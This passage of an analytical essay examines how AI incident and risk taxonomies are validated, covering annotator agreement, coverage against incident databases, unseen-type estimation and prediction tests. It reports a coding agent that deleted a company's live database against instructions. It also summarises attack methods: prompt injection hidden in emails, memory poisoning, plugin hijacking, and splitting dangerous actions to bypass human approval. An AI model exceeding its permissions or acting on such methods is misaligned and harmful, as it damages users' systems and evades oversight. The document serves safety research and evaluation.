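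Shared training data could produce such errors. Most models were probably trained on the same news stories about a famous incident, and perhaps on the labels that people had already given it and the taxonomies themselves. The 23 documents in the agent-risk study include the MIT repository, an OWASP list and the report on multi-agent risks, so the models may have reproduced what other people wrote about these documents. Human experts share sources too, but researchers can ask them what they have read.

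However, models do not always agree. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models labelled descriptions of rituals, and the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.23, compared with 0.57 between people. The difference was largest for features that people found easy, such as singing in unison, for which kappa was 0.92 between human coders and 0.27 between models.

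Results are more encouraging for recent models on clearer tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with three trained human coders, using codebooks from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and the models disagreed with one another on the same texts as the humans did. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement in both groups. Even if the models' labels are wrong, researchers can therefore run several models on a draft taxonomy and use their disagreements to find unclear definitions before paying experts to label.

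When models produce the final labels, people still need to check a random sample without seeing the models' answers. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) did this for its taxonomy of failures. In a separate check, a second human annotator trained on different cases and then labelled 150 failures without seeing earlier labels. The two main reviewers were a person and a language model, so the paper calls their kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 "human-LLM agreement" and treats them only as supporting evidence.

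### Reliable categories that may not be real

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about what agreement proves. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is a taxonomy with a detailed codebook. In the 1960s and 1970s, studies found that psychiatrists often gave the same patient different diagnoses. The third edition, in 1980, replaced short descriptions with explicit lists of symptoms, and its field trials reported better agreement for many major categories.

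In the field trials for the fifth edition, which came out in 2013, two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, on different occasions. Agreement varied widely:

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

Critics found the lower figures alarming. The trials' organisers replied that separate interviews are a harder and more realistic test than having two clinicians judge the same interview, because patients say different things on different days. Most studies of AI incidents use the easier test, in which both coders read the same reports. Agreement would probably be lower if each coder investigated the incidents independently.

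In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wrote that the DSM was reliable but lacked validity. Its diagnoses are based on groups of symptoms, and he doubted that these groups correspond to distinct illnesses. Two people can both meet the criteria for major depression with only one symptom in common. Similarly, doctors might agree perfectly about which patients have chest pain, even though some have heart disease and others have indigestion.

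Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association's manual classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Even if psychiatrists had agreed on every case, for a kappa of 1, their agreement would not have been evidence that it was a disorder.

The psychiatrists Kendell and Jablensky argued in 2003 that few diagnoses had been shown to be distinct conditions, but that many were useful because they helped to predict how a patient would fare and which treatment would work. Their argument depends on evidence about patients' later health, which agreement between clinicians can't provide.

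The same question about symptoms and causes applies to AI taxonomies. Annotators using MAST could become very good at recognising when an agent repeats a step. But the agent may do so because it has lost the conversation history or because it fails to detect when it should stop. MAST lists these as separate failure modes, and each would need a different repair. To find out whether "step repetition" is a helpful category, researchers would have to check whether its failures have similar causes or respond to the same repair.

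## Tests of coverage against recorded incidents

Coders can agree on every label while using a taxonomy that leaves out a whole kind of harm. In a coverage test, researchers look for such gaps by trying to assign each of a set of recorded incidents to a category and counting those that fit none.

Incidents can expose a gap that no reviewer thought of, so this test may be stricter than expert review. But someone still has to decide which incidents the taxonomy should cover and what counts as a suitable category for them. Paeth and colleagues describe a taxonomy in the AI Incident Database that classifies the technical causes of failures. A deepfake that deceives voters has worked as its maker intended, so there is no technical failure to classify. This doesn't count against the taxonomy, because its designers never meant it to cover such cases.

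*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and maps them to OWASP's list of ten agent risks. Kumar and colleagues judged 36 events to be outside the list's scope and matched each of the other 451 to at least one category. The list therefore covers 100% of the events in scope and 93% of all the events. Readers need both figures, because researchers can always reach 100% if they can declare an event out of scope after seeing that it doesn't fit. Kumar and colleagues published their mapping rules, which is a reasonable safeguard.

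### 133 incidents and no misfits

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) presents a taxonomy of nine domains, divided into 53 more specific threats, meant to help companies estimate what AI failures might cost them. Huwyler classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and reports that every one fit into the taxonomy.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
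|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| Poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, drift and theft of intellectual property, combined | 9 | 7% |

The paper does not mention a second coder, so perhaps nobody else checked whether the categories suited the incidents. The paper is also inconsistent about the incidents Huwyler tested. The results section dates them from 30 May to 17 November 2025, while the methods section gives 2019 to 2025. The methods section names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but in the results misuse is far ahead and biases are among six domains that together account for nine incidents. These discrepancies may be left over from an earlier draft, but a reader who wanted to repeat the test would not know which incidents to use.

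Huwyler had also consulted the AI Incident Database, along with OWASP's frequency ratings, when deciding which specific threats to prioritise. The test cases therefore came from a source that had already influenced the taxonomy.

The bigger problem is that the two largest domains are so broad. Misuse includes any use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes". Unreliable outputs include false or illogical answers and unsafe content. Together they covered 117 of the 133 incidents (88%), leaving 16 for the other seven domains. A taxonomy with just two categories, misuse by people and failure of the AI, could probably have covered all 133, but it would hardly help an auditor decide what to check.

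A stricter test would have required each incident to fit one of the 53 specific threats, but the published counts cover only the nine domains. Even some of the specific threats are broad. A cloned voice that asks a grandmother for money, a fake speech by a candidate and a fake nude image of a classmate could all go under "deepfake generation", although each needs different safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as an unanswered question whether a taxonomy can cover every incident without becoming too coarse to be informative.

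Huwyler recommends the taxonomy to auditors as a definitive checklist "for completeness". The incident test can't support that, because six of the nine domains averaged one or two incidents each. So few incidents provide almost no evidence about whether those six domains are well chosen, or whether the taxonomy is missing another domain in which incidents are rarely recorded.

### The most that zero misfits can show

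Suppose that the 133 incidents were a random sample from the database and that Huwyler would have noticed every misfit. If a share p of all incidents in the database were misfits, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

(1 − p)^133.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.2%. With 95% confidence, then, at most 2.2% of incidents from the same source lack a suitable category. The limit falls slowly as the sample grows:

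| Incidents, all of which fit | Upper limit on the share of misfits |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 133 | 2.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) described it. If 2.2% of them did not fit a taxonomy, that would be about 32 incidents, and all of them could be examples of the same neglected risk.

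Both assumptions favour the taxonomy. If Huwyler would have noticed only half the misfits, the limit would double to about 4.5%. A single coder who wants the taxonomy to succeed might well notice fewer than half, since broad categories are easy to stretch.

The incidents are also unlikely to be independent, because collections of incidents often rely heavily on a few sources. Kumar and colleagues found that 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis traced back to one website. Leaving those out raised the share of records with actual harm from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. Coverage could shift in the same way if one source reported mostly incidents that were easy to classify.

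The limit also applies only while incidents stay much the same. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* gives the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods and designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It might have covered every incident of its time, but most incidents today would fall under "other". Testing a taxonomy on incidents that occurred after its publication would reveal this loss of coverage.

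### Risks with nowhere else to go

Full coverage can also come from instructions that leave the coder no alternative. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face, to study how developers describe their own models' risks. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from these sections, and the researchers later reduced them to 2,863 distinct risks.

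The language model then sorted the risks using two taxonomies, the MIT repository's seven domains and an older Google DeepMind taxonomy with six categories. None of the six categories covers AI systems that work badly, though developers often mention such problems, for example when a model cannot handle long texts. The instructions required the language model to put every risk into one of the six categories, with no "none of these" option.

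Under the DeepMind taxonomy, more than 62% of the risks were classified as "representation and toxicity harms". The equivalent category held 44% under the MIT taxonomy, which has a domain for system failures. Rao and colleagues explain that risks the older DeepMind taxonomy could not clearly accommodate had all been put in that category. Both taxonomies covered 100% of the risks, so coverage alone would not have shown that the DeepMind taxonomy lacked a category for system failures.

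An unusually large category may therefore be a sign that the taxonomy is missing something, though some harms really are common. Researchers can check these categories first by reading a random sample of the incidents in each. Huwyler's 81 misuse incidents would be a good place to start. Coders should also always be able to answer "none of these", and researchers should publish how often coders choose it.

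### A missing category or a neglected one

Rao and colleagues then compared developers' worries with the risks that researchers had described, taken from the MIT repository, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used the seven MIT domains for all three. The table shows the five domains for which they give a figure or a limit for every source.

| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
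|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the other incidents developers had in mind did occur. Discrimination and toxicity made up 27% of incidents, compared with 44% of developers' risks, and system failures made up 24%, compared with 37%. Developers most underrepresented malicious use. One of its subdomains, "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", accounted for 15% of all incidents, including deepfake videos that cheated Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues conclude that malicious use and misinformation are blind spots for both developers and researchers.

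But the MIT repository already had a subdomain for fraud, which is how Rao and colleagues were able to count the cases. An incident with no suitable category shows that a taxonomy is incomplete and that a category should be added or redefined. When an incident type is common in the record but rare in the literature, people may be giving an existing category too little attention. The remedy here is to spend more time testing for fraud, and the taxonomy can stay as it is.

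A category's share of published risks may also show little about how much attention it gets. If one framework covers fraud in a single entry and another splits discrimination into five, discrimination will have five times the share, even if the second framework's authors consider fraud more urgent.

The developers' figures also count duplicated risk sections. Of the model cards with a risk section, 96% had one that exactly matched another card's, so the percentages mostly describe a small number of texts that many developers copied. A developer who copied a paragraph about bias may not have considered fraud at all.

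For researchers, the gap in malicious use is only five percentage points, and part of it may come from the labelling. People labelled the risks in the repository, while a language model labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried the same model on the repository, it matched the human labels 83% of the time, and it put 32 risks under malicious use that people had put elsewhere, about 3% of the repository's entries at the time. The model may also have missed some malicious uses, so the net effect is unclear, but a five-point gap is too small to be strong evidence of a blind spot. The gap for developers is too large for this kind of error to explain.

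The incident shares also allow a rough check on Huwyler's result. None of Huwyler's nine domains mentions lost jobs, pollution or the concentration of power, but Rao and colleagues put 4% of incidents under socioeconomic and environmental harms. At that rate, a sample of 133 should contain about five such incidents and has less than a 1% chance of containing none. The mix of incidents may have changed by 2025. Some of these incidents may also fit Huwyler's domains because of what caused them, since a company could do social damage by misusing AI. If neither is the case, a few probably went into domains that didn't suit them.

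### Which incidents enter a database

According to Mengesha and colleagues, only 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions (84%). The OECD runs a larger database that finds news stories automatically. It had 9,218 incidents, but some events are counted twice because the software may treat articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart.

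Submitters' interests and a company's fame can both affect which incidents get recorded. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook had each deployed the system involved in about 6% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Those shares may partly reflect the heavy press coverage both companies receive, as well as their large numbers of users.

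The language of the sources also matters. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used language models to search hundreds of millions of news articles, mainly in English and Chinese, and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. Their method tends to count one incident as several. In a test, it produced 476 groups from 351 known incidents. The true number of incidents may therefore be nearer 40,000, which is still more than 25 times the number in the AI Incident Database.

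The mix of incidents also differs. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18% of RiskNet, but at most about 2% of the AI Incident Database as Rao and colleagues classified it. Attacks on AI systems make up 9% of RiskNet and 1% of the AI Incident Database. Some of this difference may come from labelling errors, since the model that labelled RiskNet was not very accurate at choosing subdomains, and some may come from the different years the two collections cover. Even so, a taxonomy for AI security could look much more or less complete depending on which collection is used to test it.

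Slow and widely spread harms are especially likely to be missing from incident records, because they are far harder to find than a chatbot that says something shocking to an American user. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem.

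These obstacles compound over the six steps that an event must pass to enter a public database. Suppose a dramatic event has a 90% chance of passing each step and a slow harm has a 30% chance. The dramatic event then has a 53% chance of entering the database and the slow harm has about a 0.07% chance, which makes the dramatic event 729 times as likely to be recorded.

For this reason, the small share of socioeconomic harms among recorded incidents is weak evidence that researchers worry about them too much. Rao and colleagues make the same point and describe researchers' attention to these harms as forward-looking.

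The number of incidents in a category is hard to interpret for another reason, which is that it combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

The number of recorded incidents can rise even as a technology becomes safer. If use doubles and each use becomes half as harmful, total harm stays the same, but the number of recorded incidents rises by 50% if journalists report a 50% larger share of the harm.

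In Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, recorded incidents rose while the estimated share of bad responses fell. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them, and found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures, they estimated that conversations in which users sought support for such thoughts rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about a third.

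The estimates are rough because they assume other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for twelve entries to be close to the true count. A taxonomy that covers 95% of recorded incidents could therefore cover far less than 95% of the harm that AI does, or slightly more.

### Harms that have not happened

The absence of incidents rarely shows that a category is unnecessary, even though incidents can show that one is needed. Suppose a kind of AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance of its not happening in six years, roughly the age of the AI Incident Database, is 0.98^6, or about 89%, compared with 100% if it were impossible. Six years without one therefore multiply the odds that it is impossible by only 1.13.

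Even this assumes that the yearly risk has stayed constant. If the harm requires a more capable AI system than any that existed in those years, the absence of recorded incidents is no evidence about what will happen once such a system exists.

The absence of a visible harm from a sample of incidents is much better evidence that the harm is uncommon than that it never occurs. If someone claimed that a harm made up 5% of the incidents in a database, and a random sample of 133 contained none, the claim would almost certainly be wrong. If it were true, such a sample would occur only about once in 900 tries. A designer could reasonably drop the category for that harm from a list of the most frequent incidents, but should keep it in a taxonomy meant to be complete.

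Researchers can broaden the test by including near misses and demonstrations. In 2025, security researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. No customer is known to have been harmed, so Kumar and colleagues recorded it as a demonstration. Demonstrations and attempts without actual harm make up 303 of their 487 records. The OECD's database also lists 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. A taxonomy that also covers these cases has passed a broader test, but that test still includes only dangers that somebody has thought to demonstrate or report.

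Recorded incidents can also reveal gaps in the tests that developers run. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 test cases for AI agents in which an attacker always causes the problem. Their catalogue contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

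### Estimating the types that nobody has seen

A better coverage test would start with the incidents and bring in the taxonomy last:

1. Draw incidents at random, from several sources if possible, and merge duplicate reports of the same event.
2. Ask people who have not seen the taxonomy to sort the incidents into types. They need a rule fixed in advance, for example that two incidents are of the same type if the same safeguard would have prevented both.
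3. Count the types that appear only once and the types that appear exactly twice.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many types the sample missed.
5. Open the taxonomy and check whether each type has a suitable category.

Ecologists use the same approach to estimate how many species live in a forest when they have caught only some of them. They have probably found most of the species if nearly every animal they catch belongs to one they have already seen many times, but many more must remain if they keep catching new ones.

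Suppose, with invented numbers, that people sort 200 incidents into 60 types, of which 24 appear once and 12 appear twice. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type:

types seen once / incidents = 24/200 = 12%.

Of the 200 incidents, 24 are each the only one of their type. If the incidents arrived in random order, there was a 24 in 200 chance that the last one was among these 24, and so was of a type not found in the first 199. The chance that the 201st incident will be of a new type should be nearly the same.

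An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for the total number of types:

types seen + (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 60 + 24²/(2 × 12) = 84.

This formula gives roughly the right total when all types are equally common. But some types are much rarer than others, and a sample tends to miss the rarest, so the true total is probably higher than 84. A taxonomy with a category for all 60 observed types might therefore lack one for some of the 24 or more unobserved types.

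Designers often revise a taxonomy until every recorded incident fits, then report full coverage. The same counts can correct for this fault. Suppose the original taxonomy had no suitable category for 9 of the 24 types that appeared once. The designers add a category for every misfit, and all 200 incidents fit. The formula for zero misfits would give an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of future incidents that don't fit. But by Good–Turing reasoning, about 9 in 200 future incidents (4.5%) will be of a new type that the revised taxonomy does not suit.

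In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a procedure similar to the sorting part of this test, but applied it to incident responses instead of risks. They started from an MIT taxonomy of 23 kinds of measure, drawn entirely from published frameworks. A language model grouped the responses described in thousands of news articles into new draft categories, which the researchers compared with the MIT taxonomy by hand. They had to add nine subcategories, including court action, compensation and denial of responsibility. When the model labelled the responses using the extended taxonomy, 9,629 of its 23,994 labels (40%) belonged to the new subcategories.

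Some of the items that did not fit were arguably out of scope, since denying responsibility does not reduce risk. Even so, the result is very different from 133 out of 133. Sorting the material before applying the existing categories probably made the gaps easier to see.

The estimates of unseen types depend on several assumptions, perhaps most of all on how finely the sorters divide the incidents. If they treated each of the 200 incidents as its own type, every type would appear once, and the estimated chance that the next incident is a new type would be 100%. If they used only two broad types, the estimate would be close to zero. The estimates therefore mean little without the rule for what counts as the same type. A second group should also sort the incidents independently to show how much the estimates depend on the sorters.

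Small sorting errors also matter, because the formulas rely on the rarest types. If six of the 24 types that appeared once were really examples of common types, correcting the error would lower the chance of a new type from 12% to 9%, and Chao's minimum from 84 to about 68. Duplicate reports instead make both estimates too low, because a type that should appear once appears twice.

The formulas also assume that incidents are drawn independently from an unchanging source. News about AI tends to come in waves, and a widely reported scam may lead both to imitations and to more reporting of similar scams. New AI abilities can create types of incident that could not have occurred when the researchers drew their sample.

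Finally, the estimates include only types that could have appeared in the source. An unfair credit-scoring model that no journalist hears about is not among the 84 types, however many news reports are sampled. To count such harms, researchers would have to add sources that don't depend on news coverage, such as complaints to regulators, court records and companies' own logs, and include countries where few people report in English.

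## Tests of whether a taxonomy predicts or helps

A taxonomy that fits every recorded incident may fit later incidents poorly, and it may not help anyone find a hazard. To test prediction, researchers can freeze a taxonomy and apply it to later incidents or attacks. To test usefulness, they can give people or AI systems the same task with and without the taxonomy and compare their scores.

A taxonomy can pass one test and fail the other. Very broad categories could pass the test of prediction but fail the test of helpfulness, while a detailed list of flaws in current AI agents could help a security team a great deal but be obsolete within a year.

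### Freezing a taxonomy

A frozen test needs the taxonomy's original text, including its definitions, and later cases, preferably chosen by someone unfamiliar with the taxonomy. Raters then decide whether each case fits a specific category, only a broad heading, or neither. A category can reasonably count as specific if an engineer who read its definition before the event would probably have tested for that kind of failure.

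It helps to run the same test on other taxonomies of the same age. If none had a category for a later failure, that failure was probably hard to foresee. If one did, the designers of the others could perhaps have foreseen it too.

### A list from 2019

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 17 ways machine-learning systems fail: 11 kinds of attack and six unintended failures. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, revised an early version after feedback from groups across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. Prompt injection got its name almost three years later, in September 2022, and language-model agents that use tools became common after that.

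The table compares the original definitions with six later kinds of failure.

| Later failure | Closest entry in 2019 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A user types instructions that override the developer's | Reprogramming ML system | Broad heading |
| An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads | Reprogramming ML system | Broad heading, and a poor fit |
| An attacker makes an agent misuse its tools | No entry mentions tools or permissions | None |
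| An agent destroys something while doing its assigned task | Side effects | Close, but only for reinforcement learning |
| An attacker plants instructions in an agent's long-term memory | Poisoning attack | Poor fit, since the entry concerns training |
| A plugin contains hidden instructions for the agent | Attacking the ML supply chain | Broad heading, since the entry concerns downloaded models |

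"Reprogramming" meant using a specially crafted query to make a system do a task its creator never intended. The example was an image classifier that researchers had repurposed to count squares. Telling a customer-service chatbot to ignore its instructions and write an essay is quite similar. Siva Kumar and colleagues also noted that the attacker needs no unauthorised access, which is also true of prompt injection.

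But their definition assumes that the attacker sends the query. In the more dangerous form of prompt injection, an innocent user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains the attacker's instructions. An engineer who worked through the 2019 list would have had a reason to test malicious queries from users, but little reason to test for instructions hidden in an email. "Perturbation attack", another possible match, has the same limitation, and its examples are small changes to an input, such as noise in an X-ray image.

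The list does better on accidents. Its example of a side effect is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. The coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database made a similar mistake. The definition's wording is dated, since it mentions only reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, but the idea still applies.

So the list had broad headings for some of these failures but no specific heading for prompt injection or for an agent whose tools an attacker has taken over. A generous rater might count "reprogramming" as a specific match for the first row of the table, but that would be harder to argue for the second or third.

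A category for untrusted content that a system treats as instructions was conceivable in 2019, because security engineers had known since the 1990s that attackers could hide database commands in text that a website treated as ordinary data. However, few models in 2019 could follow written instructions, and Siva Kumar and colleagues gave an example from the literature for each failure. Giving examples makes a list more credible, but it tends to exclude failures that nobody has demonstrated yet.

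The 23 outside partners could hardly have been expected to fill this gap. Their feedback apparently helped with how people would use the list, but it wasn't evidence about attacks that would appear three years later. Siva Kumar and colleagues warned that the document might be incomplete. Wide use of the list also didn't show that it could predict new attacks. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) referred readers to the list's 11 categories of attack about a year before prompt injection had a name.

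### Poor foresight or proper maintenance

Designers may add a category because they overlooked something or because the technology changed, and the number of additions doesn't show which. In May 2026, Microsoft's online version of the 2019 list still had the same 17 entries, although Microsoft describes it as a document that will evolve. Microsoft had put newer failures in other documents, such as its 2025 taxonomy of agent failures, so the unchanged list doesn't show that the original anticipated everything. The company's guide for ranking AI security flaws, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), is organised around the old list but now also refers readers to a separate classification of AI vulnerabilities. Someone who found only the 2019 page would find no entry for prompt injection.

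MITRE has instead kept adding to one catalogue. According to the creation dates in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue began in October 2020 and gained an entry for prompt injection in October 2023, about 13 months after the attack was named. MITRE (2023) says the additions that autumn drew on cases from the same year. In one, a malicious website could take control of a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation history. In another, prompt injection gave an attacker access to the server behind a mathematics chatbot.

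ATLAS is meant to record attacks that people have observed or realistically demonstrated, so adding prompt injection after such cases was proper maintenance. Still, thirteen months is a long time for a security team to wait. If MITRE had claimed in 2020 that the catalogue covered all future attacks, the need to add prompt injection would have refuted that claim.

Three dates help separate the explanations: when a failure first became possible, when somebody first described it publicly, and when the designers added it to their taxonomy. A long gap between the public description and the addition suggests poor maintenance. If the failure was already possible when the designers published the taxonomy but nobody had described it, they lacked foresight, as did everyone else. If it became possible only later, they could have offered at most a fairly general category for it.

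Researchers testing whether a taxonomy predicted a risk have to check an entry's old names as well as its creation date. The ATLAS entry "AI Agent Tool Invocation" has a creation date of October 2023, but MITRE's *Updates* (2025) shows that it used to be called "LLM Plugin Compromise". A retrospective test that used only current names would give MITRE too much credit for recognizing the danger from agents early.

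Large revisions are ambiguous for another reason. MITRE (2026) reports that one project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. Some may describe attacks that had no place in an earlier edition, which would count against that edition's completeness, but others may just divide an existing technique more finely.

#### A year of attacks on agents

Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures came closer to a frozen test, because its red team compared the April 2025 edition with the following year of attacks. Microsoft reports some clear successes alongside the seven new categories. Its testers most consistently exploited the bypassing of human approval, which the first edition had included. Some attackers wore people down with repeated requests, and others split a dangerous action into steps that each seemed harmless. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an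 agent remembers between sessions, was also common, and the first edition had singled it out in a case study.

Microsoft doesn't report how many failures its testers found or what share fitted the first edition, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The bigger problem is that the people who wrote the taxonomy also carried out the attacks. Testers tend to find what they look for, and a team that expects memory poisoning will try it often. Microsoft now tells red teams to treat the new categories as mandatory, which is sensible for security but will make next year's results harder to interpret. Withholding the taxonomy from half the testers would show how much of its success comes from directing their attention.

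#### MAST outside its original setting

Other researchers have applied MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, to systems its designers never examined. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three forecasting failures with MAST's entries. Two fit well, including one in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier agents had found any real evidence. The third, in which agents seeking consensus settled near a midpoint, did not fit any single entry.

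*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people and keep information private. Two of its five failure modes in finding and delegating to other agents have no counterpart in MAST, including one in which a useful capability goes undiscovered. MAST was based on studies of agents that share a workspace and a coordinator, so this result mostly shows the limits of its scope. The result is also to be expected, because researchers presenting a new taxonomy have a reason to emphasise what the old one lacks.

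### Finding threats with a list of categories

Security researchers have more experience testing whether taxonomies are useful. Crossman and colleagues describe threat modelling as identifying the threats to a system, analysing its weaknesses and recommending safeguards. Analysts often do this with STRIDE, which lists six types of security threat, or LINDDUN, a similar scheme for privacy.

In a 2015 study of STRIDE, Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen asked 57 final-year master's students in computer science to analyse a software system in teams. About four-fifths of the threats the students reported were valid, but they missed nearly two-thirds of the threats they should have found. They produced slightly fewer than two valid threats an hour. In an earlier series of studies, the same researchers measured correctness, completeness and speed for LINDDUN. They called the results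 encouraging but saw room for improvement.

These measurements are much better than asking the students whether they liked STRIDE, as an interview study might. But the STRIDE study had no group working without the categories. The method helped considerably if students without it would have overlooked 80% of the threats, but did harm if they would have overlooked 50%. Experienced analysts might also get more from it than students, or need it less.

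The choice of reference answers can also favour a taxonomy. Crossman and colleagues describe ThreatModeling-LLM, a project that used Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, which is based on STRIDE, to generate the threats for 50 banking systems. Experts then checked the threats. If the experts only confirmed or corrected the tool's output, an analyst who found a real threat outside STRIDE's six types would have received no credit, and STRIDE would have seemed more complete than it was.

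#### Does a list narrow attention?

A list of hazards may make people look harder for the items on it and less hard for everything else. The car experiment gives some reason to worry about this, though its participants were estimating frequencies rather than looking for hazards. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published a closer comparison in 1995, a software inspection experiment in which 48 graduate students, in teams of three, searched requirements documents for faults. Some reviewers used no particular method, some used a checklist, and others followed a scenario, which gave instructions for finding one class of fault.

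Reviewers with the checklist did no better than those with no method, while reviewers with scenarios found more faults overall. Those with scenarios were better at finding the faults their scenario covered and no worse at finding the rest, so concentrating on one class of fault did not seem to narrow their attention. Some later replications failed to reproduce the advantage of scenarios, and faults in a requirements document are quite different from hazards in an AI system. Still, the result suggests that a taxonomy may help more if it comes with instructions for finding each kind of failure, and that researchers should test whether a taxonomy narrows attention rather than assume it does.

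Language models can also search for hazards, and running the same model many times with different lists is cheap. But the best-known taxonomies are probably in the models' training data, so leaving one out of the instructions doesn't create a true comparison group.

### Repairing agents with MAST

Cemri and colleagues tested whether MAST could help developers improve systems of agents. They used its categories to diagnose failures in two systems, then tried two remedies in each. One was rewriting the agents' instructions, for example to keep each agent to its role. The other was changing how the agents passed work to one another. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, this change let agents return to earlier steps instead of always moving forward.

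On 32 programming tasks, ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the new instructions and to 40.6% with the new structure. On mathematics problems, the new instructions raised AG2's accuracy by about five percentage points. The new structure helped AG2 about as much with one underlying language model but made hardly any difference with another.

Most taxonomies lack measured gains like these, but the gains are modest. ChatDev's improvement amounts to five more tasks out of 32, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple fixes were not enough to make such systems reliable.

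The experiment also compared the repaired systems only with the originals, not with systems repaired without MAST. A developer who read the same records and noticed that agents ignored their roles might well have made the same changes. The gains therefore show that repairs based on a MAST diagnosis can work, but not whether a diagnosis made without MAST would have worked as well.

A fairer test would give developers, or a repairing AI model, the same failed runs with one of three kinds of help:

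- labels from MAST, with its definitions;
- an ordinary written explanation of what went wrong, with no fixed categories;
- MAST labels taken at random from other runs.

Every developer should have the same number of attempts and the same computing budget, and the final score should come from new tasks. Random labels serve as a control, because any unfamiliar suggestion may prompt a developer to look again. If they helped as much as the correct labels, the diagnosis would have contributed nothing.

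### Plausible trees of customer feedback

A study of customer feedback shows that a taxonomy's apparent quality can be a poor guide to how well it serves its purpose. Companies sort complaints and requests into categories to count problems and send each one to the right team. *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (Chellingi, G and Bagal, 2026) compares six taxonomies, three for each of two products. One product had 1,940 feedback records and the other had 5,000. For each product, one taxonomy was already in use, and an AI coding agent had generated the other two from identical inputs.

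They first used a language model for the usual checks, such as whether each category's name matched its description and whether it sat under a sensible parent category. All six taxonomies did well, and the generated ones covered more of the terms in the products' documentation. These results might reasonably have led a company to replace its existing taxonomy with a generated one.

Chellingi and colleagues then measured leakage, the share of feedback records that ended up in more than one top-level branch, because a team that owns one branch cannot handle such a record alone. They also measured modularity, which is positive if problems in the same record share a branch more often than they would in a random division, and negative if they do so less often.

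| Taxonomy | Documented terms covered | Leakage | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, in use | 72% | 19.8% | 0.34 |
| Smaller set, first generated | 74% | 49.8% | 0.12 |
| Smaller set, second generated | 86% | 76.4% | −0.12 |
| Larger set, in use | 80% | 19.3% | 0.43 |
| Larger set, first generated | 91% | 34.7% | 0.08 |
| Larger set, second generated | 90% | 39.3% | 0.16 |

For the smaller set, the taxonomy with the best coverage had by far the worst leakage. Chellingi and colleagues argue that the two are linked, because the easiest way to cover more terms is to create a category for each one, even when several describe parts of the same problem. The designers of an AI risk taxonomy could raise its coverage in the same way. A leaked medical record might then go separately to the privacy, security and health teams, with nobody responsible for the whole incident.

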